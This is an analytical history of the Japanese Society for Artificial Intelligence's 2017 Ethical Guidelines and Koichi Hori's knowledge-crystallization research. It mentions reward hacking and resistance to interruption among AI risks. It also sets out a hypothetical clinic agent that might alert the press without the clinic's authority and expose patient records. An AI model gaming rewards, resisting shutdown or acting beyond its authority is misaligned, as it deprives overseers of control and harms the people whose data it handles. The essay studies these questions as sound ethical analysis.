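# Koichi Hori and the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence's 2017 Ethical Guidelines

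## Koichi Hori's research and the origins of the JSAI Ethics Committee

Koichi Hori (堀浩一) is a Japanese artificial intelligence researcher who taught at the University of Tokyo until March 2022. He sat on the committee of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence (JSAI) that wrote its ethical guidelines. JSAI had set up this Ethics Committee in 2014 under Yutaka Matsuo (松尾豊), a specialist in web mining and deep learning who also worked at the University of Tokyo. The committee published a ten-article draft in June 2016, and JSAI announced the final version (the 2017 Guidelines) on 28 February 2017, after its board had approved it. The first eight articles are for researchers, and the ninth and last sets out what AI itself must do to become a member or quasi-member of society.

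Hori received his doctorate in engineering from the University of Tokyo in March 1984. He first worked at the National Institute of Japanese Literature, an unusual post for an engineer, where he rose from assistant to associate professor in 1986. According to the University of Tokyo's *令和3年度退職教員の紹介*, a notice on retiring staff, he returned to the university in April 1988 and became a full professor in December 1997. When he retired, he was in the department of aeronautics and astronautics, and his field was artificial intelligence. He was president of JSAI in 2008-09 and became an adviser to it in 2010.

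### Helping people create knowledge

Hori started out in knowledge acquisition, in which engineers interviewed a specialist, wrote down what the specialist knew in a form a computer could process, and built a program that applied it to new cases. Getting the knowledge out of people turned out to be very hard. According to a biographical note on Hori in the 2016 article *人工知能と倫理* ("Artificial Intelligence and Ethics"), he ran into this difficulty and concluded that researchers should support the creation of knowledge instead of trying to acquire it. He moved into creativity support, which develops software that helps people form new ideas and leaves the work itself to them.

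The move reflected Hori's view of knowledge. *Do Knowledge Assets Really Exist in the World* (Hori, 2005) contrasts the classic view, that knowledge is well articulated and universal, with his own view that it changes with its context. RCAST's *知識創造活用サイクルの変革*, a project description from his laboratory, compares knowledge to a liquid. An organisation that captures part of it and stores it for later use will be disappointed. Textbooks and handbooks hold only a small part of what skilled people know. If that is right, an expert may be unable to state her rules because much of what she knows takes shape only when she faces a particular problem.

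*Organic Perspectives of Knowledge Management* (Hori, Nakakoji and colleagues, 2004) gives an example from clothing shops, where Hori and a colleague analysed conversations between sales clerks and customers. A good clerk gave the customer facts about a jacket, but also told her a story about wearing it to a wedding party and how the other guests would see her. The clerk could not have prepared the story in advance, because it depended on the customer's circumstances. Telling it added to what the clerk knew about the jacket and changed what the customer wanted.

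Hori calls the general process "knowledge liquidization and crystallization". It starts with an existing text, such as a report or an interview transcript. Liquidization breaks the text into small units and adds links between them, so that each unit can connect with many others. Crystallization begins when someone brings a new problem. The program selects the relevant units and calculates a new arrangement of them. The user studies the arrangement, forms a new idea from what they notice, and writes it down. That text can then go back into the store for the next round.

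Hori and colleagues set three requirements for any such system: small elements, rich possible connections among them, and enough room in the result for the user to imagine something new. The third is unusual because most software aims at a finished answer. These systems had "no notion of complete or correct", only of more or less relevant, and the user judged whether the material was valid. The group thought organisations also need stable, structured information, but objected that generalised knowledge works only within the context that produced it.

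Hori's main program of this kind was the Knowledge Nebula Crystallizer. The 2004 paper introduces it with an account of a graduate student called Jane, who uploads a two-page thesis plan and about ten seconds later receives several reports, each arranging her research group's past work from a different viewpoint. The authors call this account fictionalized, so it shows only what they wanted the system to do.

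A version for designing trade-show booths is more informative because people used it. *Knowledge Nebula Crystallizer for Knowledge Liquidization & Crystallization* describes this version, which Amitani and Hori built with a Japanese advertising company. The company's planners had to stay in a back office during a show and learned about visitors mainly from questionnaires, which covered only what the planners had thought to ask.

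The input came from planners and visitors. Planners marked the objects in their booth on a map and noted the effect each should have. Visitors walked round the booths for up to an hour with a recording device, then watched the recording and reported what they had looked at, thought and done. The researchers collected these reports from nine people at World PC Expo 2001 and twelve at the Tokyo Motor Show the same year, and divided them into units, each linking an object, a thought about it and an action.

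A planner then typed a keyword, such as "main stage". The program widened the search to related words, using a table of how often words occurred together in the visitors' reports. In that setting "presentation" counts as close to "stage", a link an ordinary thesaurus would miss. The program retrieved the matching units, calculated their similarity and placed similar units close together on a two-dimensional map, without making a recommendation. The planner could also choose the axes, for example two companies' names, and look in the corner where reports about both would gather. Moving, grouping and labelling the units changed the program's table of related words, so the next search reflected the planner's thinking.

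One visitor to the motor show reported seeing a booth attendant pose for a photograph with a smiling family, and thought of bringing his own children. A planner who read this thought of inviting existing customers' families, who would feel like special guests and put other visitors in a good mood. At the PC show, a visitor saw laser printers at one booth, looked for them at the next but found none, and left with a low opinion of the second booth. This startled the planners, who had never considered what the neighbouring booth was displaying.

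These anecdotes are good but weak evidence for the program. Amitani and Hori did not compare planners who had the program with planners who only read the interviews, and one of the two researchers summarised the printer episode himself. The detailed interviews may account for most of the benefit. In a later journal paper, *知識創造過程を支援するための方法とシステムの研究* (2005), Amitani and Hori examined the method through user studies and discussions with professional designers.

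The laboratory also applied the approach to the design of industrial moulds and satellites. Hori, Akaishi and colleagues reported on the satellite project in *Study on dynamic structuring of knowledge sources for creativity support* (2006), and named as their original finding that liquidization is harder and more important than crystallization. Most earlier research had concentrated on extracting structure from data and paid little attention to loosening structure that people had already imposed. Hori's 2007 book, 『創造活動支援の理論と応用』 (*Theory and Application of Creative Activity Support*), brought the theory together. According to nishio's online reading notes of the same title, the book includes a model of creative work as a self-organising system and psychological models of how people generate ideas and relax constraints.

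### Substitute or amplifier

Hori (2016) expressed the thinking behind these programs as a contrast between two views of AI in *「ＡＩ研究開発ガイドライン」へむけて*, slides and a draft essay that he submitted to a government panel on AI guidelines. In the classic view, which he called the "human substitute" view, human intelligence sits in a brain, artificial intelligence sits in a machine, and the machine can take the person's place. In his alternative, the "intelligence amplifier" view, intelligence belongs to people, their tools and their surroundings taken together, and AI strengthens what people do. The booth program is an amplifier in this sense because it produces nothing useful without the planner.

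The same tool can amplify some workers and substitute for others. If it lets one planner do the work of three, it amplifies that planner and substitutes for the other two. Hori's distinction therefore describes the designer's aim better than it predicts what an employer will do with the tool.

Hori wrote that he had thought of the amplifiers he built as "just tools" and had not given much thought to their ethics. No user had ever asked his group an ethical question about its systems. By 2016 he expected that to change as amplifiers spread into daily life in forms people do not notice. He thought amplifiers might even raise worse ethical problems than substitutes. A robot that replaces a clerk is visibly a robot, but when someone uses an amplifier, it becomes hard to separate the person's thinking from the machine's contribution. This was Hori's personal view, and he went on to propose his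 own guidelines for AI developers.

### The 2014 cover and the founding of the committee

Hori's interest in ethics grew out of his tools, while JSAI's is usually traced to a magazine cover. In January 2014 the society changed the name of its journal from *Journal of JSAI* to *Artificial Intelligence* to reach readers outside the field, and gave it a new look. Matsuo and Kurihara (2014) explained the choice of cover in that issue's preface, *Announcement on name change and new cover design*. An open competition had brought in about 100 designs in four weeks. Directors, editors and the general public voted, and the winner came first with the editors and the public and second with the directors. It depicted AI in everyday life as a vacuum cleaner that had become intelligent. Matsuo and Kurihara admitted that they had "worried about whether it would be appropriate". They mentioned how past presidents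 and current members might react to such a large change, but did not mention women.

The drawing showed a young woman holding a broom, with a thick cable plugged into her back. Critics called it sexist for equating women with housework, and some on social media thought the choice reflected a society whose leaders and members were overwhelmingly men. The editors apologised on 9 January. According to *Japan academics sorry for 'robot' cleaning woman cover* (2014), an AFP report, they denied intending to discriminate but conceded that the design gave "room for the interpretation that women should clean".

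JSAI's journal ran a special feature on the dispute over its cover design in March 2014. It included contributions from outside the field, such as Ikeda and Yamasak's *Analyses on Opinions and Arguments of the Cover Design* (2014), written from the standpoint of visual representation studies. In January 2015, Osawa's *Announcement about the Renewal of the Cover Design of "Artificial Intelligence"* (2015) presented a new design and summarized the arguments. The society had an Ethics Committee before the end of 2014.

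*The Development of AI Ethics in Japan* (2023), a scholarly history, calls the start of Japan's official work on AI ethics the "direct result" of the controversy over the cover. According to this history, Arisa Ema, a JSAI member who studies science and technology in society, successfully lobbied for the committee during the backlash. Hiromitsu Hattori, a computer scientist on the committee, provides some support for this account. In his biographical note in *人工知能と倫理*, he traced his interest in AI and society to the public reaction to the cover. He went on to found a study group on the subject with Ema and other volunteers.

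The committee itself gave different reasons in public. At an open discussion during the society's annual conference in June 2015, it said its purpose was to think through the social effects of AI. JSAI's *第3回 人工知能学会 倫理委員会* (2016), its report of the session, covers jobs, regulation and the committee's role but does not mention the cover. Hori was on the panel, but the report records no remarks by him. In June 2016 the committee explained its motives in a short set of slides, JSAI's *人工知能学会倫理委員会とは*. AI was booming, and the members feared that someone outside the field would rush out a set of "three laws of AI" without proper thought. They also wanted to keep the subject from becoming a political or marketing tool and to give researchers a voice in the debate.

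*人工知能と倫理* (Matsuo, Nishida and colleagues, 2016), a joint article that all nine members signed that September, placed the committee among other efforts of the time, such as OpenAI and the Future of Life Institute. The February 2017 announcement, which also circulated in Korean as *일본인공지능학회 윤리지침에 대하여* (JSAI, 2017), referred to work since 2014 on the relationship between AI and society.

This silence is only weak evidence against a link between the cover and the committee. A learned society has little reason to keep bringing up its own embarrassment, and the committee wrote these texts one to three years after the event, when the AI boom was much larger. The timing, Hattori's note and the 2023 history together make it likely that the cover prompted the committee's creation, but "direct result" is a strong phrase to base mainly on one retrospective account. The affair also did not set the committee's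 agenda. The committee spent its public sessions on jobs, regulation and fear of AI, and the 2017 Guidelines do not mention sexism.

Matsuo, who chaired the Ethics Committee from 2014, had been editor-in-chief of the journal in 2012-13 and had co-signed the preface defending the cover. His co-author Satoshi Kurihara sat on the June 2015 panel. The people closest to the mistake took a leading part in what followed, which can be read as taking responsibility or as keeping the matter among insiders.

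In June 2016 JSAI listed nine committee members. Five were AI researchers: Matsuo, Hori, Hattori, Toyoaki Nishida of Kyoto University and Hideaki Takeda of the National Institute of Informatics. The others were Ema, the novelist Satoshi Hase, the businessman Makoto Shiono and the science writer Katsue Nagakura. The 2023 history names a different novelist, Taiyo Fujii, perhaps because the membership had changed by then.

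Hori was thus an ordinary member while the committee drafted the guidelines. A new chair took over in 2018. JSAI's news list for 6 August 2018 includes the new chair's greeting and an updated list of members, but not the chair's name. Neither Hori's 2016 biography nor his university's retirement notice mentions the post, and it is unconfirmed whether he ever held it. The committee has continued since he retired from the university, and in June 2026 JSAI posted a set of proposals on its fortieth-anniversary page.

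## How the guidelines were drafted and what they ask of researchers

Matsuo told a public meeting in May 2017 that the Ethics Committee's members first discussed what AI ethics was but reached no common answer, and that they found it hard even to agree on what AI was. According to JSAI's detailed report of the meeting, they settled on a project about research ethics that could give their discussions a basis. The committee's slides of June 2016 present the resulting code as one concrete proposal on which the members wanted other people's opinions.

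### From draft to adoption

The draft code is dated 6 June 2016, the day the committee held an open discussion at JSAI's annual conference. The committee noted above the text that the draft was for gathering comments and was not the society's official position. JSAI put the draft online the next day, and many media outlets, including the broadcaster NHK, reported on it. According to JSAI's news list, the society posted an account of the discussion on 30 June, with replies to comments collected at the venue. The committee also took comments online and finished a revised version in December.

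The English and Korean announcements of the Guidelines differ on when ethics specialists and JSAI's editorial committee commented on the draft. In the English version, Matsuo (2017) placed their comments before the December revision. In the Korean version, the comments come after that revision and are followed by further changes before approval. Matsuo said in May 2017 that the Board of Directors had also given feedback. By the time the board approved the text, the "code" (綱領) had become "guidelines" (指針).

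Hori's part in this is hard to make out. He signed the committee's September 2016 article and sat on the May 2017 panel. JSAI's summary of the panel discussion attributes several remarks only to "another panelist" or "the panelists", so some of them may be his. The draft and the Guidelines are committee texts that don't credit any wording to individuals, so it would be a guess to say that Hori wrote or inspired a particular article in either text.

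### Where the committee saw the danger

The joint article *人工知能と倫理*, published in September 2016, gives the committee's reasoning most fully. According to a footnote, the committee had largely agreed on the views in it, so Hori can be taken to share its general position, though perhaps not to endorse every sentence. The article divides the subject into four parts: the risk from AI itself, the ethics of the people who build and use it, its effects on jobs and education, and questions of law and social norms.

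Most of the experts on the committee doubted, for technical reasons, that AI itself was a danger. Writers such as Ray Kurzweil and Nick Bostrom had popularized the idea of an intelligence that rewrites itself and escapes human control, but nobody had a workable method for building one. The article cites other researchers who were tired of the subject. Andrew Ng, who led research at the Chinese company Baidu, compared fear of AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, two leaders of deep learning research, thought people were confusing intelligence with drives that humans evolved and machines lack, such as the will to survive.

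The committee did not entirely dismiss the risk, conceding that experts had misjudged technologies before. It was also convinced by two types of machine learning accident described in a paper by Google researchers. In one, the designer gives a system the wrong objective. In the other, the system finds an easy way to collect its reward that defeats the designer's purpose. These accidents do not fit neatly into the committee's division between dangerous machines and dangerous people, because the system causes harm without rebelling and without anyone intending it.

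The committee thought the more immediate risk came from people. In July 2016, police in Dallas had killed a barricaded suspect with a bomb mounted on a robot. The members granted that a remote-controlled machine was hardly AI, but they thought the world needed to discuss military uses early. They also thought manipulation had received too little attention. People easily become attached to anything that converses with them, and a program that knew someone well enough might sell them things, draw them into wrongdoing or make them fall in love. The article mentions a television programme about a man who had fallen in love with the Chinese chatbot Xiaoice and could not stop using it. Because the committee saw people as the source of the danger, the article presents the draft, a code of conduct for people, as a sensible first step.

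This was a judgement about the technology of 2016. AI systems have since begun to write code for AI research and carry out some research tasks, so the committee's technical reason for doubting the risk is now weaker.

### Tutiya's case for a code

The philosopher Shun Tutiya argued for a code in the slides for his talk at the June 2016 discussion, *「人工知能の倫理」?* ("'The Ethics of AI'?"). He thought AI researchers were not yet entitled to talk about the ethics of AI, because they had not decided what responsibility they bore to society for their results and were only one element in a society that would contain AI. A code would address both problems by defining that responsibility and showing that researchers understood the ethics of ordinary citizens and were willing to explain their specialist knowledge in terms others could follow. Tutiya compared it to the Hippocratic oath and said researchers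 needed to declare that they were not a cult.

He then sorted the draft's articles into the duties of any citizen (those on harm to others, law, privacy and fairness) and the duties of a profession (those on honesty, verification, enlightening the public, accountability and self-improvement). He found overlaps and confusion among the professional duties, and advised the committee not to declare anything its members could not do.

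The adopted text is tidier and promises less, as Tutiya had advised, though other commentators may have given the same advice. The committee merged six of the draft's articles into three and added two new ones.

| 2016 draft code | 2017 Guidelines | Main change in the Japanese text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Contribution to humanity | Article 1 | A duty to eliminate threats became a duty to try |
| 2 Honest conduct | Article 6 | The duty to explain now covers only AI the member worked on |
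| 3 Fairness | Article 4 | No list of grounds for discrimination |
| 4 Self-improvement | Article 8 | Joined to dialogue with society |
| 5 Verification and warning | Article 7 | Joined to the prevention of misuse |
| 6 Enlightening society | Article 8 | Learning from society instead of correcting it |
| 7 Compliance with the law | Article 2 | No provision for laws that do not fit the technology |
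| 8 Respect for others | Article 2 | No duty to repair unintended harm |
| 9 Privacy | Article 3 | No detailed rules on consent |
| 10 Accountability | Article 7 | A duty to stop misuse became a duty to try |
| None | Article 5 | New article on safety and control |
| None | Article 9 | New article on AI itself |

The preamble also changed. The draft said that AI might affect humanity in ways its developers had not foreseen, and that their work might do harm whether or not they intended it. The 2017 preamble mentions harm only through abuse and misuse. This brings it closer to the September article, which treats people as the main risk, but it omits the draft's well-made point about unintended harm.

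### Two versions of different strength

*The Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence Ethical Guidelines*, the official English text, is stricter than the Japanese text. At the end of the English preamble, members "shall undertake and comply with these guidelines", while in the Japanese they endeavour (心がける) to act with the text as their guide. Under Article 1, members "need to eliminate" threats to human safety in the English but try to eliminate them in the Japanese. Under Article 4, they "will not be biased" in the English but take care not to discriminate in the Japanese.

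In several of these places the English is closer to the 2016 draft than to the Japanese text JSAI adopted. The draft had researchers swear to comply and included a plain duty to eliminate threats. The description of AI as a "resource" in the English Article 4 also comes from the draft and is missing from the adopted Japanese. The most likely explanation is that the translator worked from an intermediate version and the committee softened the Japanese afterwards. This would also fit the order of events in the Korean version, which puts a last round of changes after December. A reader who knows only the English will think members took on firmer duties than they did.

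### Articles 1 to 8

At the May 2017 meeting, Ema classed the Guidelines as mostly research ethics, meaning the social responsibility of researchers. This is why they do not cover employment or education, although the committee had discussed both at length in its September article.

Article 1 commits members to the peace, safety, welfare and public interest of humanity, and to basic human rights and cultural diversity. Article 2, which is more specific, requires members to respect the law, intellectual property and their contracts, and forbids them to damage other people's information or property or to use AI with the intention of harming anyone, directly or indirectly. The final guidelines dropped two provisions that were in the draft. One required researchers who judged that existing law did not fit the technology to take professional responsibility for what followed, which came close to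 implying that a conscientious researcher might break a bad law. The other prohibited unauthorised access to other people's systems and data.

The draft had barred researchers from using personal information for a new purpose without the person's consent, and had applied the duty to respect privacy to systems containing AI as well as to researchers. Article 3 replaces this with a general duty to respect privacy and handle personal information as the law requires. The committee's September article had pointed out a difficulty with relying on the law. Japanese law defines personal information by whether it can identify someone, which depends on how good the identifying software is, so data that is anonymous today may become identifiable once there is a better classifier.

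Under Article 4, members should be fair in developing and using AI, recognise that it may bring unfairness and inequality, and try to make it available to everyone on equal terms.

**Safety and control.** Article 5 is new, although the draft's first article mentioned threats to safety. Under it, members acknowledge responsibility for keeping AI safe and under control. When they develop or use AI, they always pay attention to safety, controllability and necessary confidentiality. They also try to give users suitable information and warnings. The English version is stronger, with members "ensuring" that users receive them.

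These are mostly duties to be aware of something. The article does not define control or give a test for it, such as whether an operator can stop the system. It also sets no level of risk at which a member should hold a system back. A developer who thought hard about controllability but released a system nobody could reliably stop might still claim to have followed it. The committee knew of more concrete work, since its September article mentions Google DeepMind's research on learning systems that do not resist interruption. Still, the guidelines' article establishes that control is the specialist's concern, which the draft had not done.

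Article 6 requires members to make no false or unclear claims and to explain the technical limits and problems of AI truthfully and scientifically. This could be demanding during an AI boom, because researchers seeking money or attention have reasons to be vague about what a system cannot do. In the Japanese text, the duty to explain covers AI that the member has researched and developed, while in the English it covers "AI systems" in general. If a journalist asked a member about a rival's product, the English text would therefore require the member to explain its weaknesses, while the Japanese would require only that the member not mislead. Article 6 may be the easiest of the eight articles for outsiders to check, since they can compare what a researcher claims with what the system does.

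Article 7 carries the strongest duty in the Japanese text. Members examine the results of the AI they have developed, and if they find a potential danger, they *must* warn society. The committee kept "must" here but weakened it elsewhere. Because the duty is to warn the public, telling an employer or a funding body would not be enough.

The guidelines also ask members to recognise that others may misuse their work to cause harm, and to try to prevent it. The draft had required a researcher who discovered misuse to demand an explanation from the person responsible and, if the explanation was inadequate, to take steps to stop the misuse. That would have been a lot to ask of a single academic facing a company or an army. At the May 2017 discussion, Makoto Shiono, the businessman on the committee, brought up autonomous weapons and asked Danit Gal how far engineers should join the debate about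 them. Gal, who chaired the outreach committee of an AI ethics initiative at the engineering association IEEE, answered that engineers should keep possible misuse in mind as they work. She then asked the panel whether engineers should develop such technology even if they could. Some panelists answered that engineers should think of good uses. Others objected that nobody can tell in advance what is good, so researchers should imagine the social effects as far as they can, with some system for assessing possible misuse.

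The last part of Article 7 protects people who discover or report misuse. In the English version they shall suffer no loss, while in the Japanese version members try to ensure that they suffer no disadvantage. The Japanese is more realistic, because JSAI is a learned society and employers decide whether to dismiss a whistleblower. But the article leaves a researcher in a difficult position if she finds a danger in her company's product. Under Article 2 she should respect her contract, under Article 5 she should pay attention to confidentiality, and under Article 7 she should warn the public. The Guidelines do not rank these duties, and JSAI offers no body she could ask for a ruling.

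The sixth article of the draft was headed "enlightening society" (社会の啓蒙). Researchers were to instruct the public on what AI could and could not do, and to argue for what they believed correct where society held mistaken views. Under Article 8 of the final Guidelines, researchers must still try to improve public understanding, but they must also accept that society holds many views, learn from them in earnest and maintain a dialogue. They must also work to improve their own abilities and support others who want to do the same. Gal thought the duty to learn from society made the Guidelines unique.

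This is the clearest change of attitude between the two texts. As late as September 2016, the committee wrote about experts' irritation at public fears and the need to spread a correct understanding of AI.

### Why JSAI did not enforce them

The Guidelines had no complaints procedure or penalties. Matsuo wrote in the announcement that JSAI had no pressing plan to check whether submitted papers or particular research projects conformed to them. The aim was to start a dialogue by "expressing what is obvious", namely that the society does its research for the benefit of the public. He quoted Tutiya's remark that people needed to know researchers were "not mad scientists". The committee would review the text if most of the public and most members came to want a practical process.

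In May 2017, a member of the public asked whether the Guidelines would restrict research. The panel replied that they would not, but that researchers should use them to reflect on their own work. Shiono asked Gal whether the IEEE's much longer document on AI ethics was binding. Gal said the short answer was no, but the longer answer was yes, because the IEEE also writes technical standards that can put its recommendations into effect.

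Matsuo's defence is partly convincing. A committee that could not agree on a definition of AI could not judge which papers violated Article 5, and early enforcement might have made poor rules hard to change. But his condition for going further was weak because he did not explain how to find out what a majority of the public wanted. People who doubt AI researchers' good faith will also learn little from the researchers' own statement that they mean well.

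*The Development of AI Ethics in Japan* is more critical, treating the Guidelines as an early case of a pattern in Japanese policy in which official bodies adopt agreeable principles without any means of applying them. It connects this pattern with "ethics-washing", the use of such principles to hold off regulation. On this reading, JSAI treated public concern as a misunderstanding to clear up. The announcement supports that reading better than Article 8 does, since a duty to learn from society makes little sense if society is simply misinformed. But there was no procedure for applying the article, so members could ignore what they heard.

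### Sexism and Article 4

The same author correctly points out that the Guidelines never mention sexism or gender discrimination, although the dispute over the 2014 cover led to the committee's creation. The drafting history strengthens the criticism. The third article of the 2016 draft prohibited discrimination by race, nationality, religion, sex, occupation or disability, but the committee removed the whole list before adoption, and Matsuo gave no reason in his announcement.

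Article 4 covers discrimination in general terms, and a member who built a hiring program that marked women down would clearly breach it. The list may have been cut in the general tidying, along with much other detail. But the Japanese text of Article 4 concerns fairness in the development and use of AI, so it would not obviously apply to the complaints of 2014, which were about a drawing on a journal cover and who ran the society. The draft article had opened more broadly, stating that researchers are always fair and do not discriminate. JSAI's outline of its organisation now includes a separate anti-harassment policy, so the society has since dealt with part of its members' conduct towards one another outside the Guidelines.

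### After 2017

The committee's later work involved more discussion than rule-making. JSAI's news for 2017 to 2019 includes conference sessions on AI and security technology and on whether AI research is free, as well as a new prize for work on AI's ethical, legal and social issues. On 25 April 2023, the committee's site carried a message in the name of the whole society on large generative models, the models behind chatbots and image generators. The proposals for JSAI's fortieth anniversary followed on 13 June 2026.

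The Guidelines appear unchanged since the board approved them in 2017. Neither the news for 2017 to 2019 nor JSAI's later list, which runs from August 2021 to June 2026, announces a revision, and the committee's website still has them under their original name. Their closing clause allows the committee to meet to review them when necessary, with the board's approval.

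## Article 9: asking AI itself to follow the guidelines

Article 9 is the only article with a machine as its subject. In the English version, AI "must abide by the policies described above" as JSAI members do "in order to become a member or a quasi-member of society". It took up more of the public discussion in May 2017 than any other article.

### A condition of membership

Article 9 sets a condition that an AI must meet to join society, but meeting it would not guarantee admission. The article does not predict that AI will join society or recommend that it should, and the condition does not apply to a program that nobody proposes to admit. The committee did not define "quasi-member" or say who would decide whether an AI qualifies. It is also hard to see who could break the article, since its requirement falls on the AI system. A member who builds a system that ignores privacy law may breach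 Articles 3 and 5, but not Article 9.

In the Japanese text, AI "must be able to comply" (遵守できなければならない), while in the English it must comply. The Japanese heading, roughly "a call for AI to comply with ethics", is closer to the English. The difference may come from the board. According to JSAI's *【開催報告（詳細版）】2017年度人工知能学会全国大会「公開討論：人工知能学会 倫理委員会」* (2017), the detailed record of the May discussion, Hideaki Takeda said that the board's deliberations had turned "should" into "endeavour to" in places. He did not link this to Article 9, so the explanation is a guess.

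Under the English wording, an AI that breaks a rule fails the condition. This is a harsher standard than we apply to people, who often break rules and remain members of society. Under the Japanese wording, the AI must be able to follow the rules, so a single lapse would not be enough to fail it. This is closer to the ordinary view of responsibility, that it is fair to blame people for breaking a rule only if they were able to follow it.

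The Japanese wording also excludes some cases that the English might include. A program that only plays shogi never leaks personal data, but only because it has none, so it would be odd to say that it respects privacy. The drawback is that ability is harder to check than conduct, since an examiner who has watched a system in a hundred cases still has to guess what it will do in the next one.

### Where the article came from

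The 2016 draft code had no such article, so the committee must have added it between June 2016 and the board's approval in early 2017.

One possible source of Article 9 is Shun Tutiya's talk at the June discussion. Tutiya advised the committee that the code needed a "meta-clause" on observing the code and having it observed. Article 9 could be the second half of that advice, with AI as the party that researchers cause to observe the code. But Tutiya did not specify that party on his slide, and colleagues or students are more obvious candidates. The same slide mentions the special character of AI products and, in English, "the machine question", which is also the title of a 2012 book by the philosopher David Gunkel on whether machines can be moral agents or deserve moral consideration. Tutiya therefore raised the subject with the committee, but neither Matsuo's announcement nor the record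 of the May discussion credits him with the article.

The committee's own idea of an "artificial person" (人工人) is a likelier source. It came up in a discussion of self-driving cars in *人工知能と倫理*, the joint article of September 2016. At the time, the driver of a car was liable for a crash. In February 2016 the American road safety regulator had told Google that it would regard the AI in the company's car as the driver. The committee expected that greater automation would sometimes shift liability to the manufacturer and would require new kinds of insurance. It also discussed whether AI might acquire its own legal status, alongside natural persons and legal persons such as companies. Artificial persons might compete on safety as companies compete for profit.

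Toyoaki Nishida, who co-signed that article, said in May 2017 that he had pushed for Article 9, and gave what he called a more practical reason for it. He expected AI to soon make decisions by itself that affected people's lives, as in driving, or their property, as in financial trading. Society would want to prevent harmful decisions, but its legal and social wisdom had developed around dealings between people. He therefore thought it made sense to give AI a social standing, or one like a company's. Nishida did not use the term "artificial person", so the link to the September article is a well-supported inference.

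### Matsuo's explanation

Matsuo called the Guidelines "reflexive", meaning that they also apply to things made in accordance with them. He compared this to Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. In May he added that the rule was recursive, so a high-level AI would have to comply, as would any AI it made. JSAI's *【Report】Open Discussion* (2017), the English account of the talks, records his caveat that the technology did not yet exist.

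The comparison with Asimov fits only in part. Asimov wrote his laws for robots and ranked them, so that protecting people comes before obeying them. JSAI wrote eight articles for professionals, did not rank them, and then extended them to machines. In September 2016, the committee noted that Asimov's laws cause various problems in his own stories. It wished for an equally simple set of laws for AI, but found that there were too many issues to condense.

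Matsuo's other reason was cultural. Cartoons such as *Astro Boy*, about a robot boy, and *Doraemon*, about a robot cat, had inspired Japanese researchers, and he thought they made it easy for many people to imagine AI as a member of society. In May he added the "eight million gods" of Japanese tradition and Japan's large number of industrial robots per head, which he took as signs of low resistance to robots. *The Development of AI Ethics in Japan* is more sceptical. It treats Article 9 as an example of how science fiction in Japan draws the public in while emphasising the benefits of robots over the risks. It also cites scholars who dispute the view, often presented by AI researchers, that a blurred line between people and machines is a Japanese trait.

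The cultural argument explains at most why a Japanese audience might find the article natural. It gives no reason to think a machine could comply with it. Nishida's argument does not depend on culture, since self-driving cars and automated trading raise the same problem in any country.

Matsuo also mentioned the European Union's debate over legal personhood for robots, and said that the article was there to prompt questions about what it means to be a member of society and what it would mean for AI to comply. He expected many readers to wonder whether this was possible, and hoped that the question would get them interested in the technology and in ethics. This is an unusual use for an article in a code of conduct, especially a code that Matsuo otherwise presented as stating the obvious.

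### Applying the articles to a machine

Neither the Guidelines nor Matsuo's announcement includes a worked example. Suppose a clinic uses an AI agent to book appointments and keep patient records, and the agent sets up smaller programs to do routine jobs.

Article 3, on privacy, is the easiest for an AI to follow. The agent can avoid showing one patient's record to another patient and use the data only as the law allows, and the staff can check its logs. If it leaks a record, however, the patient will complain to the clinic, which is still responsible for protecting patients' privacy.

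Part of Article 5 also applies to the agent, which can give patients suitable information and warnings. The duty to keep AI under control makes sense for the smaller programs too, since the agent should be able to stop them. But the agent would also have to accept control itself, by letting the staff interrupt it, correct it or switch it off. That is hard to reconcile with membership of society on the same terms as a researcher, whom nobody may switch off. The term "quasi-member" may have been meant for such a case.

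Article 7 is the most awkward to apply to an AI. It requires members to check the results of the AI they have developed and warn society of any danger. An agent could apply this by monitoring its own errors and those of its smaller programs. But if it noticed that the clinic's software had been mixing up doses and alerted the press, it would be acting without the clinic's authority and might expose patients' records. It might also be wrong, and copies of it in other clinics might make the same mistake on the same day. A sensible designer would have it tell the staff, although telling an employer is not enough for a human member under this article. The designer would have to choose between the public warning in Article 7 and the control in Article 5. The protection for people who report misuse makes sense only for a person, because the agent has no job or reputation to lose.

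Article 8 takes on a meaning the committee may not have intended when it is applied to an AI. The agent can explain to patients what AI can and cannot do. But if it "learns from society" by adjusting to whatever patients tell it, a few determined users could change how it behaves. Members must also strive to improve their abilities, which a researcher does by studying but an AI could do by rewriting itself, a scenario that most of the committee's experts thought remote. The article also expects members to learn in earnest, and the preamble appeals to their conscience, but it is unclear what would count as earnestness or conscience in a program.

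An AI therefore cannot follow these four articles "in the same manner" as a member. People would first have to write a version for machines and decide what each duty would require of an AI.

They would also need a method for making a system comply. Research on this already existed. Minao Kukita, a philosopher at Nagoya University, described it in *人工知能の倫理：何が問題なのか* (2017), a survey for the Conference toward AI Network Society, the communications ministry's expert body on AI. Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen had proposed combining fixed rules with learning from experience. Michael and Susan Anderson were working on software that would infer the rules professionals follow in real dilemmas and apply them to new cases. Article 9 does not depend on any particular method.

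### The debate of May 2017

Danit Gal, the guest from the IEEE's AI ethics initiative, praised the article as revolutionary for holding researchers and the technology itself to the same high standard. But she questioned how people could build a machine to a human standard when they do not fully understand human intelligence, and how they could hold the AI responsible for its decisions when people create the data, the algorithms and the systems. She also asked whether society should treat AI as an equal, as a servant or as something superior to people.

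Hori answered the last question by saying that the committee made no claim that AI was equal, superior or inferior to people, because society as a whole had to agree on that. He read the article as a question about what people would need to consider if someone built an AI that could be a member of society. He then asked Gal what she had meant when she used the phrase "double standard" about the article. She replied that people expect machines to be rational, moral and responsible, though no machine yet bears responsibility in that way. She said that if the Guidelines were to make AI a member of society, they had to give it duties and responsibilities, and she doubted that the committee had thought this through.

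Hori's reply answers one version of the objection, because the article is conditional and does not claim that any machine is a moral agent. According to Gunkel's book, as Kukita summarises it, the standard theories of ethics count only beings with consciousness, reason and free will as moral agents. Someone who holds such a theory, and believes that no machine could have these qualities, can accept Article 9 and conclude that no AI will ever qualify. But the reply does not address Gal's point about responsibility. Under the article, an AI would take on the duties of a member, and the committee did not explain what would happen if it failed to fulfil them, or who would compensate the victim.

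Satoshi Hase, the novelist on the committee, came closer to an answer when he said that an AI that could not communicate or account for its actions could hardly become a member of society. He also defended the human standard as the highest anyone could set for the time being. If AI became more ethical than people, or could avoid errors built into human thinking, the committee might rewrite the article.

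Gal worries that the article shifts responsibility away from the makers, but Articles 1 to 8 still bind members whatever an AI does. Nishida's comparison with companies weakens this reply to Gal, because company law often protects shareholders from the company's debts, and a similar status for AI could protect its makers unless the law prevented it.

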